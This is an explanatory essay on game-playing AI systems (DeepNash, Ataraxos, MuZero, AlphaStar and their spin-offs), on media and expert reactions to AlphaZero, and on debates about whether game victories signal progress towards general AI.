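DeepMind's first strong Stratego program, DeepNash, did not use search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) focuses on a difficulty with self-play. In the poker example, if A bluffs too often, B learns to match every bet. A then learns to stop bluffing, B learns to fold, and A starts bluffing again. Two programs that learn from each other can repeat this cycle indefinitely without improving. They need to settle on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. The middle row of the table shows A's equilibrium strategy in the poker game.

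DeepNash damps the cycle by changing the reward. Whenever a player chooses an action *a*, it pays a penalty of

η · log(π(*a*) / π_ref(*a*))

Here π(*a*) is the probability of the action under the player's current policy, π_ref(*a*) is its probability under an older reference policy, and η scales the penalty. If η is 0.2 and an action's probability has risen from a quarter under the reference policy to a half under the current one, the penalty is 0.2 × log 2, or about 0.14. The opponent receives the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum.

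With this penalty, learning settles at a stable point. The penalty distorts the rewards, so this point is not yet an equilibrium of the real game. DeepNash therefore uses the policy at that point as the new reference policy and repeats the process. In simple games, these stable points provably converge to a true equilibrium. A neural network can only approximate the procedure, so DeepMind still had to test DeepNash against people.

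In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest website for Stratego, and came third in the site's rankings. It played at an expert level, but the best human players remained ahead.

Ataraxos, built by Sokota and colleagues, surpassed them. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history, in a 20-game series with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. It then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship. The paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

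Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, with no human games. Its developers kept AlphaZero's combination of self-play, a policy and value network, and search, but had to add three things.

The first was controlling the size of the learning steps. Ataraxos makes large changes to its policy early in training, with a strong penalty that keeps its play varied, and then reduces the step size and the penalty together. When the researchers reduced the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first, then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

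They also trained a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Self-play makes this straightforward because the computer has the identities of both sides' pieces and can use them as the correct answers.

Finally, they designed a new kind of search. Before each move, Ataraxos uses the second network to sample plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces. It tries its candidate moves in these imagined positions, continues play for up to 40 moves, and averages the network's estimates of the positions it reaches. It then shifts its probabilities towards the moves that did well and picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The search never looks for a single best move, so it avoids the problem in the poker example. In the match against Niemeijer, it took about 1.3 seconds per move.

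Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses, which makes the margin more impressive. However, 20 games gave him far less opportunity to find them than the attacking program had against KataGo. Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos for only a few thousand dollars, using about one-thirtieth as many games as DeepNash and one five-hundredth of the computing cost. They used the same techniques to set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and to beat the best programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

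So hidden information required new ideas but did not rule out learning from scratch. Ataraxos still needed to play many games quickly, so its developers wrote a simulator designed to update about 10 million boards per second. They expect the approach to help with other problems only if someone can build a fast, accurate simulator for them.

### MuZero and the missing rulebook

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, searches without being given the rules. In the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*, David Silver says the motive is that the real world is messy and "no-one gives us a rulebook for how it works".

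According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to determine the position after a move, which moves are legal, and whether the game has ended. MuZero uses a learned model for all three instead.

One part of the network converts the board or screen into a set of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third part predicts the policy and value. The search works much as it does in AlphaZero, with hidden states in place of positions.

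To train the model, DeepMind takes a sequence of moves from a real game and runs the model five steps ahead along the same moves. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the predictions better match the search's choices, the rewards and the outcome. A hidden state only has to contain what is needed to predict who is winning, what to play and what reward will follow, so it doesn't have to record where the pieces are.

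MuZero still gets the list of legal moves in the actual position from the game software. Deeper in the search it can consider illegal moves, but it soon learns to give them very low probabilities because they never occur in its training games. It can also search past the end of a game, and it learns to keep predicting the same result there.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also learned 57 Atari games, which AlphaZero could not play because they have one player and award points during play. Its median score across the Atari games was about 20 times that of human testers, with random play counted as zero.

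These experiments tested Bengio's point. In Go, the learned model was as useful as the real rules, even when MuZero searched for 10 seconds per move after training with searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari games, extra search helped much less, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari. A learned model can therefore replace a perfect one in a game with simple rules, but Bengio's warning seems to hold even for 1980s video games.

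MuZero also had unlimited access to the real games for practice. It used 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to need less experience used 200 million frames, or about 39 days, and had a median score about seven times the human level. Neither amount of practice would be practical for a robot that has to learn each skill on real hardware. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which random actions almost never earn a point.

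The original MuZero did not handle hidden information, and its model gave an action the same result every time. DeepMind later added chance events to the model, which let a version of MuZero learn backgammon.

### StarCraft II

StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game, lacks several of these properties. Players build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see. They do not take turns, and a game can involve thousands of actions. A player has roughly 10^26 possible actions at each moment, because they can select any group of units and send it to any point. In February 2018, Quanta Magazine wrote that AI still could not beat top players at the game.

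In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league in StarCraft II. It played all three of the game's factions and ranked above 99.8% of players on the official server. This result is exceptional but weaker than AlphaZero's, because the remaining 0.2% includes the very best players.

AlphaStar had little in common with AlphaZero beyond self-play and a neural network with policy and value outputs. It did not use tree search. It built each action in stages rather than choosing from one long list of moves. It decided what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before acting again. DeepMind capped the number of actions it could take in five seconds so that it could not win through inhuman speed alone.

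AlphaStar first learned to imitate nearly a million human games, so it did not start from zero either. The imitation continued to influence its later training. Without it, AlphaStar would have been unlikely to discover long plans through random actions. Ordinary self-play was also unreliable, because StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind therefore kept a "league" of past versions and trained special opponents to find the main agents' weaknesses.

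OpenAI took a different approach with Dota 2, another real-time team game. Its program, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019 without training on human games, after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2. But OpenAI limited the choice of characters and gave the program extra, hand-designed rewards for useful steps such as collecting gold.

Perolat and colleagues later called past opponents, human examples and extra rewards "helpful tricks" that are hard to tune and do not carry over easily to new games. These programs show that self-play can work in real time on a partly hidden map, but they relied on some of the human help that AlphaZero had removed.

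### Turning video compression into a contest

When the *Science* paper came out, Julian Schrittwieser of DeepMind told Scientific American, in *"Superhuman" AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games*, that the algorithm might help to find new medicines or guide a mathematician to a proof. The first practical use that DeepMind announced for MuZero was a more modest one, compressing YouTube videos.

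A video encoder has to decide how heavily to compress each frame. If it uses too much of its data allowance on a quiet conversation early in a video, a fast sports scene later will look poor. In the VP9 encoder, the setting for each frame is a whole number from 0 to 255. Much like a board game player, the encoder therefore makes a long series of choices from a fixed list, and their effects on one another are hard to predict.

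Unlike a board game, video compression has no opponent and no natural way to define a win. Picture quality depends on the video as well as the encoder, so a score that is excellent for a football match may be poor for a still landscape. The encoder also has to keep the file below a target size. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) first tried combining quality and size in a single score with an adjustable penalty, but they found the penalty hard to tune because no single setting suits every video.

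They solved both problems by having MuZero compete against its own past results. For each video and target size, the program keeps a running average of those results. If the new attempt and the average are both within the size limit, MuZero scores +1 for better quality and −1 for worse. If only the new attempt exceeds the limit, it scores −1. If both exceed it, the one with the smaller excess wins. The average rises as MuZero improves, so MuZero always has an opponent of about its own strength.

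In tests on 3,062 five-second clips, MuZero reduced file size by an average of 6.28% compared with the encoder's usual method, at the same measured quality. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic. Kahn's *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (2022) reports no noticeable loss of quality. Across YouTube, even a few per cent is a large amount of data.

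This project also relaxed the requirement for fixed rules. DeepMind points out that a board game is always the same environment, while people keep uploading videos unlike any the program has encountered. MuZero therefore had to learn something about compression that applied to new videos.

### Faster algorithms as games

Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* also credits two new versions of AlphaZero, AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, with finding faster ways to multiply matrices, sort data and compute hashes (short codes that help programs look up data).

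AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in 2022, looks for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. The usual method needs 8 multiplications for two 2-by-2 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs 7. Applying his method twice reduces the number for two 4-by-4 matrices from 64 to 49.

DeepMind made this a game by representing the whole task as a three-dimensional array of numbers. For 4-by-4 matrices, the array has 16 × 16 × 16, or 4,096, entries. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the array and corresponds to one multiplication. When every entry is zero, the moves together form a correct algorithm. AlphaTensor loses a point per move, so the shortest algorithm has the highest score.

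There are far too many possible moves to give each one an output, so the network proposes a sample of moves and the search considers only those. DeepMind also trained the network on artificial examples made by adding up random patterns. These are easy to make because the patterns used to build each example are already a solution to it.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method, although it works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. It also improved on the best known methods for some other sizes in ordinary arithmetic. When DeepMind rewarded it for speed on particular chips, it found methods for large matrices that ran 10% to 20% faster than commonly used ones. Within days of the announcement, two mathematicians in Austria started from one of AlphaTensor's record solutions and reduced it from 96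 multiplications to 95.

AlphaDev followed in 2023. Each of its moves adds one instruction to a short program in assembly language, which is close to the code a processor runs. AlphaDev scores points for the program's speed and for sorting test data correctly. It found a routine that sorts three numbers with 17 instructions, where the existing one used 18, and another that sorts five numbers with 42 instead of 46. The new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for very short lists but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. Developers added them to a widely used C++ library, and Google DeepMind estimates that programs now use AlphaDev's algorithms trillions of times a day.

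None of these projects faced the difficulty that Finn described, because their tasks already took place inside a computer. A robot arm's simulator only imitates the world, but AlphaTensor practised on the real task of subtracting the pattern, and anyone can check its answer exactly. MuZero practised on the same kind of encoder that YouTube uses. There was therefore no gap between practice and reality, and each attempt required almost no resources.

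People still had to turn each problem into a game, by seeing, for example, that an array could represent matrix multiplication or that a running average could serve as an opponent. The algorithm could then search for solutions in much the same way as it had searched for chess moves.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip is a harder case because its score was only an estimate of what its designers wanted. It arranges the large blocks of a computer chip, such as memory, which affects the chip's speed, size and power use. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported that the program could produce a layout in under six hours that was at least as good as those that might take human engineers months. Google has used it to help design several generations of its TPUs.

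The program places one block at a time, like a player placing stones, and gets a score at the end. It learns by trial and error, but it has no opponent and does not use tree search. Despite its name, which Google gave it only in 2024, it is related to AlphaZero but was not derived from it.

Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the results. In 2023 they reported that commercial software usually produced better layouts, and that simulated annealing often did too. Simulated annealing is a much older method that makes random changes and tends to keep the good ones. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, also argued that the *Nature* paper had left out information needed to judge its claims. Google's team replied that Kahng's group had skipped a central part of the method, training the program on earlier chips first, and had used much less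 computing power. *Nature* reviewed the paper and did not retract it, but added an addendum.

The disagreement has lasted partly because outsiders can't repeat the main experiment, since Google released code but not its TPU designs. Another reason is that AlphaChip trains on quick estimates of a layout's quality, based on the length and crowding of the wiring. The chip's actual quality becomes clear only after later design steps, which take too long to repeat after every attempt. A layout can do well on the estimates and less well on the finished chip. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it is useful, but does not establish that it beats the best alternatives. AlphaTensor's results are easier to check because anyone can count the multiplications.

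### AlphaFold and other namesakes

AlphaFold, DeepMind's most famous scientific result, did not come from AlphaZero's method. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 it clearly won the field's main competition, and its predictions were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

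In 2018, self-play seemed like a possible way to solve protein folding. Quanta Magazine noted that people already played it as an online game, Foldit, and suggested that a program could learn by trying to beat its own best score. Mandhane and colleagues later used that idea for video, but DeepMind trained AlphaFold more conventionally, on well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over several decades. AlphaFold did not play against itself or use tree search.

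AlphaFold is closer to Bratko's advice than to AlphaZero's example. Its developers could not generate unlimited correct protein structures, so they used existing knowledge as fully as they could. They designed the network around the geometry of proteins and gave it the sequences of related proteins from other species, which contain clues about which parts of a protein touch.

AlphaCode and AlphaEvolve also share only the "Alpha" name with AlphaZero. AlphaCode writes programs for coding competitions, and AlphaEvolve improves algorithms by repeatedly editing their code. Both rely on language models to propose solutions. AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, is a descendant of AlphaZero, because a proof checker gives it the exact rules and clear result that AlphaZero had in chess.

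## How game victories shaped expectations of general AI

Most people who heard about AlphaZero in December 2017 read news stories about it, not DeepMind's preprint. Within days, some of those stories had extended a result about three board games to everything people know about chess, or to running cities.

### From the preprint to the headlines

In the preprint's abstract, Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero, "given no domain knowledge except the game rules", had reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours. Later in the paper, they described the hardware and the training games, and said they had trained a separate copy of the program for each game.

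The next day the Telegraph, a British newspaper, published *Entire human chess knowledge learned and surpassed by DeepMind's AlphaZero* (2017), under a headline that ended "in four hours". But DeepMind had compared AlphaZero with Stockfish, not with all human chess knowledge. The closest it came to that comparison was an analysis of the twelve most popular human openings, all of which AlphaZero had discovered for itself. The Telegraph also reported that DeepMind's team believed the program could find cures for major illnesses in days or weeks, though the preprint does not discuss medicine.

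The story changed further as others retold it. According to The Week's *Google's AI became the world's best chess player in just four hours*, AlphaZero had learned "everything there was to know about chess" by playing thousands of games, but it had actually played about 19 million. The World Economic Forum's *Google’s AI has mastered all the chess knowledge in history* said that AlphaZero took four hours "to learn the rules", although DeepMind had programmed the rules in. It also quoted David Kramaley, who ran a chess-training website: "This algorithm could run cities, continents, universes."

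The BBC's *Google's 'superhuman' DeepMind AI claims chess crown* credited the chess victory to AlphaGo Zero, the earlier Go program. Readers could easily conclude from this error that the Go program had gone on to learn chess, a transfer from one game to another that AlphaZero did not demonstrate.

Neither the BBC nor the World Economic Forum mentioned the 5,000 TPUs that made four hours possible.

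Some coverage included more context. Crowder (2018), in *Artificial intelligence eats chess computers for lunch*, reported the 44 million practice games but wrongly placed them all in the first four hours of the nine-hour run. In NYU Tandon's *DeepMind’s Go playing software can now beat you at two more games*, the game-AI researcher Julian Togelius praised the "clever algorithm" and pointed out how many TPUs it needed. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the BBC that all three games were fairly "closed", with limited sets of rules, whereas in the real world "we don't know what is round the corner".

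Scientific organisations exaggerated too. The journal *Science* introduced the 2018 paper by Silver and colleagues with the heading "One program to rule them all", although the summary below described only a step towards a general game-playing system. The Future of Life Institute's *DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero Becomes Go Champion Without Human Assistance* (2017) called AlphaGo Zero's intelligence "notably more general" than its predecessor's. The new method was easier to reuse for other games, but the trained program could still play only Go.

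In February 2018 one enthusiast wrote in *AlphaZero just wants to play* that AI's advocates had cried wolf so often that people no longer recognised a real breakthrough, but that this time "the wolf is really here, and it has a name: AlphaZero".

### Bryson and Kissinger

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher then at the University of Bath, told the BBC that people should be cautious about DeepMind's hype. She thought good publicity helped the company hire programmers, but she said it was also "very political" because it strengthened Google's position in negotiations with governments and regulators. She gave no example, and it would be hard to show that a chess result ever won Google a concession, but news of AlphaZero did reach people who advised governments.

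Henry Kissinger, US secretary of state in the 1970s, wrote in his 2018 Atlantic essay *How the Enlightenment Ends* that he became interested in AI after hearing a conference talk about a Go program. He described AlphaZero quite accurately as a program that received only the rules, with no human games, and taught itself in a few hours. He compared those hours with the 1,500 years people had taken to reach the same level, and asked, "where will AI be in five years?"

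The comparison leaves out the millions of practice games, thousands of chips and exact simulator that made the speed possible. Anyone making a forecast for diplomacy or medicine would have to consider whether those could be practised in the same way.

Kissinger attributed AlphaZero's success to "unprecedented memorization and computation" and worried that people would mistake this for thought. He feared that machines would make decisions nobody could explain, and that governments had no philosophy for dealing with them. Machines can cause that problem without anything like human intelligence. AlphaZero mattered to his argument mainly because it made the problem seem urgent.

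### From chess to general intelligence in four steps

People rarely write out the reasoning that leads from a chess program to general AI. It goes roughly like this:

1. People need intelligence to play chess well.
2. The machine plays chess better than any person.
3. So the machine has more of whatever makes people intelligent.
4. So general AI is nearer than it was.

Almost everyone agrees that chess takes intelligence in people. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), a history of computer chess, shows how much importance early AI researchers gave this. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1973 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Computer companies in the 1950s and 1960s even looked for chess players when they hired programmers.

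The machine plays better, but it does not follow that it has more of what makes people intelligent. A person who is good at chess has usually drawn on abilities that are useful elsewhere, such as memory and planning, because people have no other way to play. A machine may be able to play well without relying on those abilities.

Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second on 480 custom chips, while research that Ensmenger cites found that human players seldom look more than a move or two ahead and rely on recognising patterns. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought, but now saw that "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess", much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

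Claude Shannon anticipated this reaction in 1950, when he wrote that a chess machine would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking. After Deep Blue, most people narrowed the meaning. AI researchers often complain that people change the standard for intelligence once a machine meets it, and sometimes the complaint is fair. But people had taken chess as a sign of general intelligence without knowing how a machine would play it, and it was reasonable to change their minds once they knew.

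AlphaZero makes the inference from game victories to general AI a little more plausible. It recognised patterns and examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, which Silver and colleagues called "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". But no person examines 80,000 positions a second, as AlphaZero did, or needs millions of practice games.

The words researchers use can hide this gap. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) revives computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint about "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND that programmers give to parts of their programs before showing that they do what the names suggest. Her examples include Demis Hassabis talking about AlphaGo's "goal" and David Silver saying that AlphaGo "thought it would win". DeepMind's engineers know that "thought it would win" refers to a number from the value network.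 Newspaper readers may not know this, and so may accept without any argument that the machine thinks.

Mitchell also questions why DeepMind called Go one of the "most challenging of domains". Go is very challenging for people, but other tasks are often harder for computers. She borrows Gary Marcus's example of charades, which requires acting, language and an understanding of what other people are thinking. She also listed conversation among the things that are especially hard for machines, but language models have since become good at it. This supports her general point that people are bad at judging which tasks are hard for computers, but it also shows that sceptics can misjudge them.

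Even if we accept the other steps, the last one, from more intelligence to general AI being nearer, fails for Deep Blue. IBM dismantled the machine straight after it beat Kasparov in 1997. Its kind of search had limited use outside games, and the revival of AI after 2010 came from neural networks trained on large datasets.

### Chess as a fruit fly

A more careful argument is that chess is a good place to discover methods that work elsewhere, even if playing it does not amount to general intelligence. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod justified spending expensive computer time on chess by calling it the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists breed *Drosophila*, a fruit fly, because it is small, cheap and quick to reproduce, and because much of what they learn from it also applies to other animals.

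Ensmenger argues that the choice of chess did AI some harm, and that computer chess produced few fundamental insights. Chess had ratings, tournaments and a huge stock of recorded games, so programmers could measure every small improvement. They came to favor whatever won games, which turned out to be deep search on ever faster machines, and gave less attention to ideas with wider uses. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had insisted in 1958 that a program should make good moves for the right reasons, but researchers soon dropped that requirement as they competed to win.

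John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made the same complaint in *AI as Sport* (1997), a review published in *Science* a month after Deep Blue's victory. He compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if researchers had spent their time breeding flies for racing. They would have produced some science, but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

In defence of chess research, Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes the argument that basic work on flies also took decades to produce practical benefits, in the form of genetic engineering. A claim that the benefits will come later is hard to test, but AlphaZero gives it some support. Kasparov wrote in a 2018 editorial that the "prosaic formula" behind Deep Blue, exhaustive search plus faster chips, had dismayed AI researchers because it needed no profound insight. He thought AlphaZero had put the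 fruit fly "back under the microscope" because a generic method had produced its own knowledge of the game.

Kasparov predicted that the approach might work in any field "where virtual knowledge can be generated". That condition has held up well. Researchers later used the method to compress video and find faster algorithms, where a computer could generate its own practice, but it made far less difference where practice was slow or expensive. Kasparov was describing how a method might spread. He gave no date for general AI, and success at games is not enough to predict one. It can teach researchers something useful about intelligence without necessarily bringing them closer to building a general AI.

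### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy", which he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for the belief that every success brings general AI closer. People who commit this fallacy assume that the field has been moving along a continuous line with AI at the end, so any improvement counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

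In 1965 Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers then arranged for him to play a program called MacHack, which beat him. They celebrated the result as an answer to his criticism of AI, although, as Ensmenger points out, that criticism never depended on his being a good chess player.

Mitchell applies the fallacy to more recent systems such as Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which journalists and companies described as first steps towards something larger. She argues that when people see a machine do something amazing in one narrow area, they tend to assume the whole field has advanced by a similar amount. In Dreyfus's view, the obstacle such people overlook is common sense.

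The monkey comparison is persuasive partly because we already know how people got to the moon. Nobody in 2017 knew the route to general AI, so nobody could be sure which achievements were steps towards it. Mitchell's inclusion of GPT-3 shows the danger of dismissing an achievement too early. In a 2021 forum discussion also titled *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that it "seems misguided" to say that GPT-3 was not a step towards general intelligence. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as StarCraft, and tasks with little. But GPT-3 could learn some new tasks from a few examples, and it belongs to the same family as the models that people were calling AGI in 2026.

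The fallacy is to conclude from a success alone that the goal is near. We also need some reason to think that whatever produced the success will work on the remaining problems. There was very little reason to think this about Deep Blue, and somewhat more about AlphaZero because the same algorithm worked in three games. But that was evidence only about other problems like those games.

### When a surprise counts as evidence

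Even if Go has little to do with general intelligence, people who expected computers to need another decade to beat the best players underestimated how fast AI was improving. They may be underestimating its progress in other areas too, so they should expect general AI somewhat sooner than they did.

How much sooner people should expect general AI after an early win at Go depends on what else could explain the win. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI in general is advancing much faster than experts believe, and that an early win has a 60% chance of happening if it is and a 30% chance if it isn't. The total probability of an early win is then 36% (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3). Fast progress accounts for a third of that, so a win raises its probability from 20% to 33%. But if Go suits self-play so well that an early win had a 50% chance even in a slow-moving field, the probability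 rises only to 23%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the special features of board games matter. The more those features explain the win, the less we can infer from it about anything else.

People also notice surprising victories more easily than surprising failures. Mitchell lists failed predictions from the same years, including a 2016 report that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020 and Elon Musk's 2019 promise of a million fully self-driving Teslas a year later. Anyone who brought their forecasts for general AI forward because of Go should have pushed them back a little when the cars did not appear. A fair test would use a list of predictions drawn up in advance.

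### What experts predicted

It is unclear how surprising AlphaGo's victory was. DeepMind's *The Podcast* repeats the common view that it came "a decade ahead of its time", but nobody had rigorously surveyed experts on the question beforehand. The estimate came from individuals such as Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, and others publicly disagreed with him before DeepMind announced its result. Go programs had been improving steadily for years, and extending the trend might have given a date about five years too late. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were not confident that computers would fail. They put the chance of a computer defeating a professional at 30% until AlphaGo played Fan Hui, and at 90% once they knew the result.

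*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported on a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. The survey included a question about AI beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. This was a much harder task than AlphaGo's, and AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games. Some journalists took the answer as a forecast that AlphaGo had already proved wrong, but AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) shows that the researchers answered in 2016, after DeepMind had announced its first victory.

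The surveys are more useful for checking whether AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero changed experts' expectations of general AI. The table lists the year by which each group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of AI at roughly human level or above.

| Survey | What the machines would have to do | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | outperform humans in all tasks | 2061 |
| 2019 | collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
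| 2022 | outperform humans in every task, unaided | 2060 |
| 2023 | outperform humans in every task, unaided | 2047 |

The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both appeared between the first two surveys, and the date moved by one year. If anything, it should have moved more, because "almost all economically relevant tasks" is an easier standard than "all tasks". The researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many individual milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had, but they apparently did not think recent progress had brought the final goal much nearer.

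The big change in forecasts of general AI came later. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and found that the expected date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the two surveys.

This does not prove that language models changed experts' minds and games did not, because the surveys reached different people, and only 49 researchers could be matched between 2016 and 2019. The 2016 group had also just seen AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so the 2016 figure may already reflect that win. But if AlphaZero had convinced the field that general AI was close, some sign of it should have appeared by 2019.

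The 2016 survey also provides the advance predictions needed for a fair test. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023) checked 32 of its milestones in February 2023 and judged that 10 had happened, with some uncertainty about borderline cases, while the experts' answers had implied about nine. AI as a whole therefore advanced about as fast as experts had expected over those years, which makes it hard to treat Go as a sign that they were systematically too cautious. But the test stops just before GPT-4 and does not cover the much faster progress since.

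### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued over what these programs implied for general AI. They had been debating since 2008 whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it likely, while Hanson expected many organisations to build advanced AI gradually, sharing and trading parts.

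After AlphaGo's success, Yudkowsky said it confirmed his predictions. Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* by comparing products with nations. A small team can make a sudden leap with one product, such as a better washing machine. A nation does so many things that no single invention changes it much, so nations grow more steadily than firms, and they lose heavily if they stop sharing with others. A Go program is like a product, while a machine that could do nearly every mental task in an economy would be more like a nation. Hanson therefore saw a leap in Go as normal for software. He said he would reconsider if someone collected data on many software projects and found a group of AI programs whose advances were unusually large and general.

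Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, returned to the subject when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. He had three main points.

The first concerned accumulated knowledge. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson believed that an AI would need a great deal of specialised knowledge in each field, and that gathering it would slow progress. People had built up knowledge of Go for centuries, but AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better. Yudkowsky had once said that "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and felt that this result supported his view.

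He then argued that one laboratory had pulled well ahead of the others without buying components from a wider market. If others could not build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's special expertise, or both.

Yudkowsky also noted that Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being far beyond them in about two years. He had always expected the fastest gains to come when an AI improved its own design. AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself, yet it progressed faster than he had thought possible. He admitted that he had lost money betting against it.

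Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. But he argued that people had access to the same system and took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. He said that if Hanson now wanted to claim that the real world contains facts no AI can learn quickly, Hanson should state that assumption openly so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

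Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, and that computer science already had many. Computers sort lists and fit statistical models far better than people can, and these methods work in a wide range of fields, but they had not produced general AI. Programmers solve most problems by combining many simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complications is most of the work. Finding another tool was therefore little evidence for or against general AI being near. He thought progress had been slow when averaged over all the things people do, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

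Hanson also proposed examining the complexity of broad, capable systems, such as the human brain and, eventually, future AI systems. A participant in the discussion suggested a more specific test, whether AI systems kept getting more capable over the long run without getting more complicated. AlphaGo Zero fitted that pattern but was only one case. Another participant complained that Hanson was treating weak evidence as no evidence. This seems fair, because a program that improved when its designers removed human knowledge is at least slightly more likely if Yudkowsky is right than if Hanson is.

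Later events have partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Language models have a fairly simple design, are trained on a very large scale, and can attempt almost any task that people can put into words. Hanson's picture of complicated combinations made this look unlikely. Yudkowsky later said that even he was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity it took to produce systems that generalise. Hanson could reply that the software around a model still matters, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and up to 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning.

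The evidence so far favours Hanson on whether one team would pull far ahead. DeepMind published its methods, and within about a year Facebook, Tencent and the volunteers behind Leela had used them to build strong programs. The leading general-purpose models of November 2026 also came from several companies, and models from three of these companies scored within three percentage points of one another on ARC-AGI-3. But Yudkowsky's main prediction was about what happens once AI systems can improve themselves without much human help, which a contest between Go programs could not have settled.

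### Effects on funding and policy

DeepMind says more than 200 million people watched AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. The match's effect on public expectations of AI is much harder to determine, because no before-and-after poll seems to have isolated it.

The clearest government reaction came from South Korea. Two days after Lee lost the last game, the government announced an investment of about one trillion won (roughly $860 million) in AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. Officials are unlikely to have planned spending on that scale in two days, so the match may have affected when and how they presented the programme more than whether it existed.

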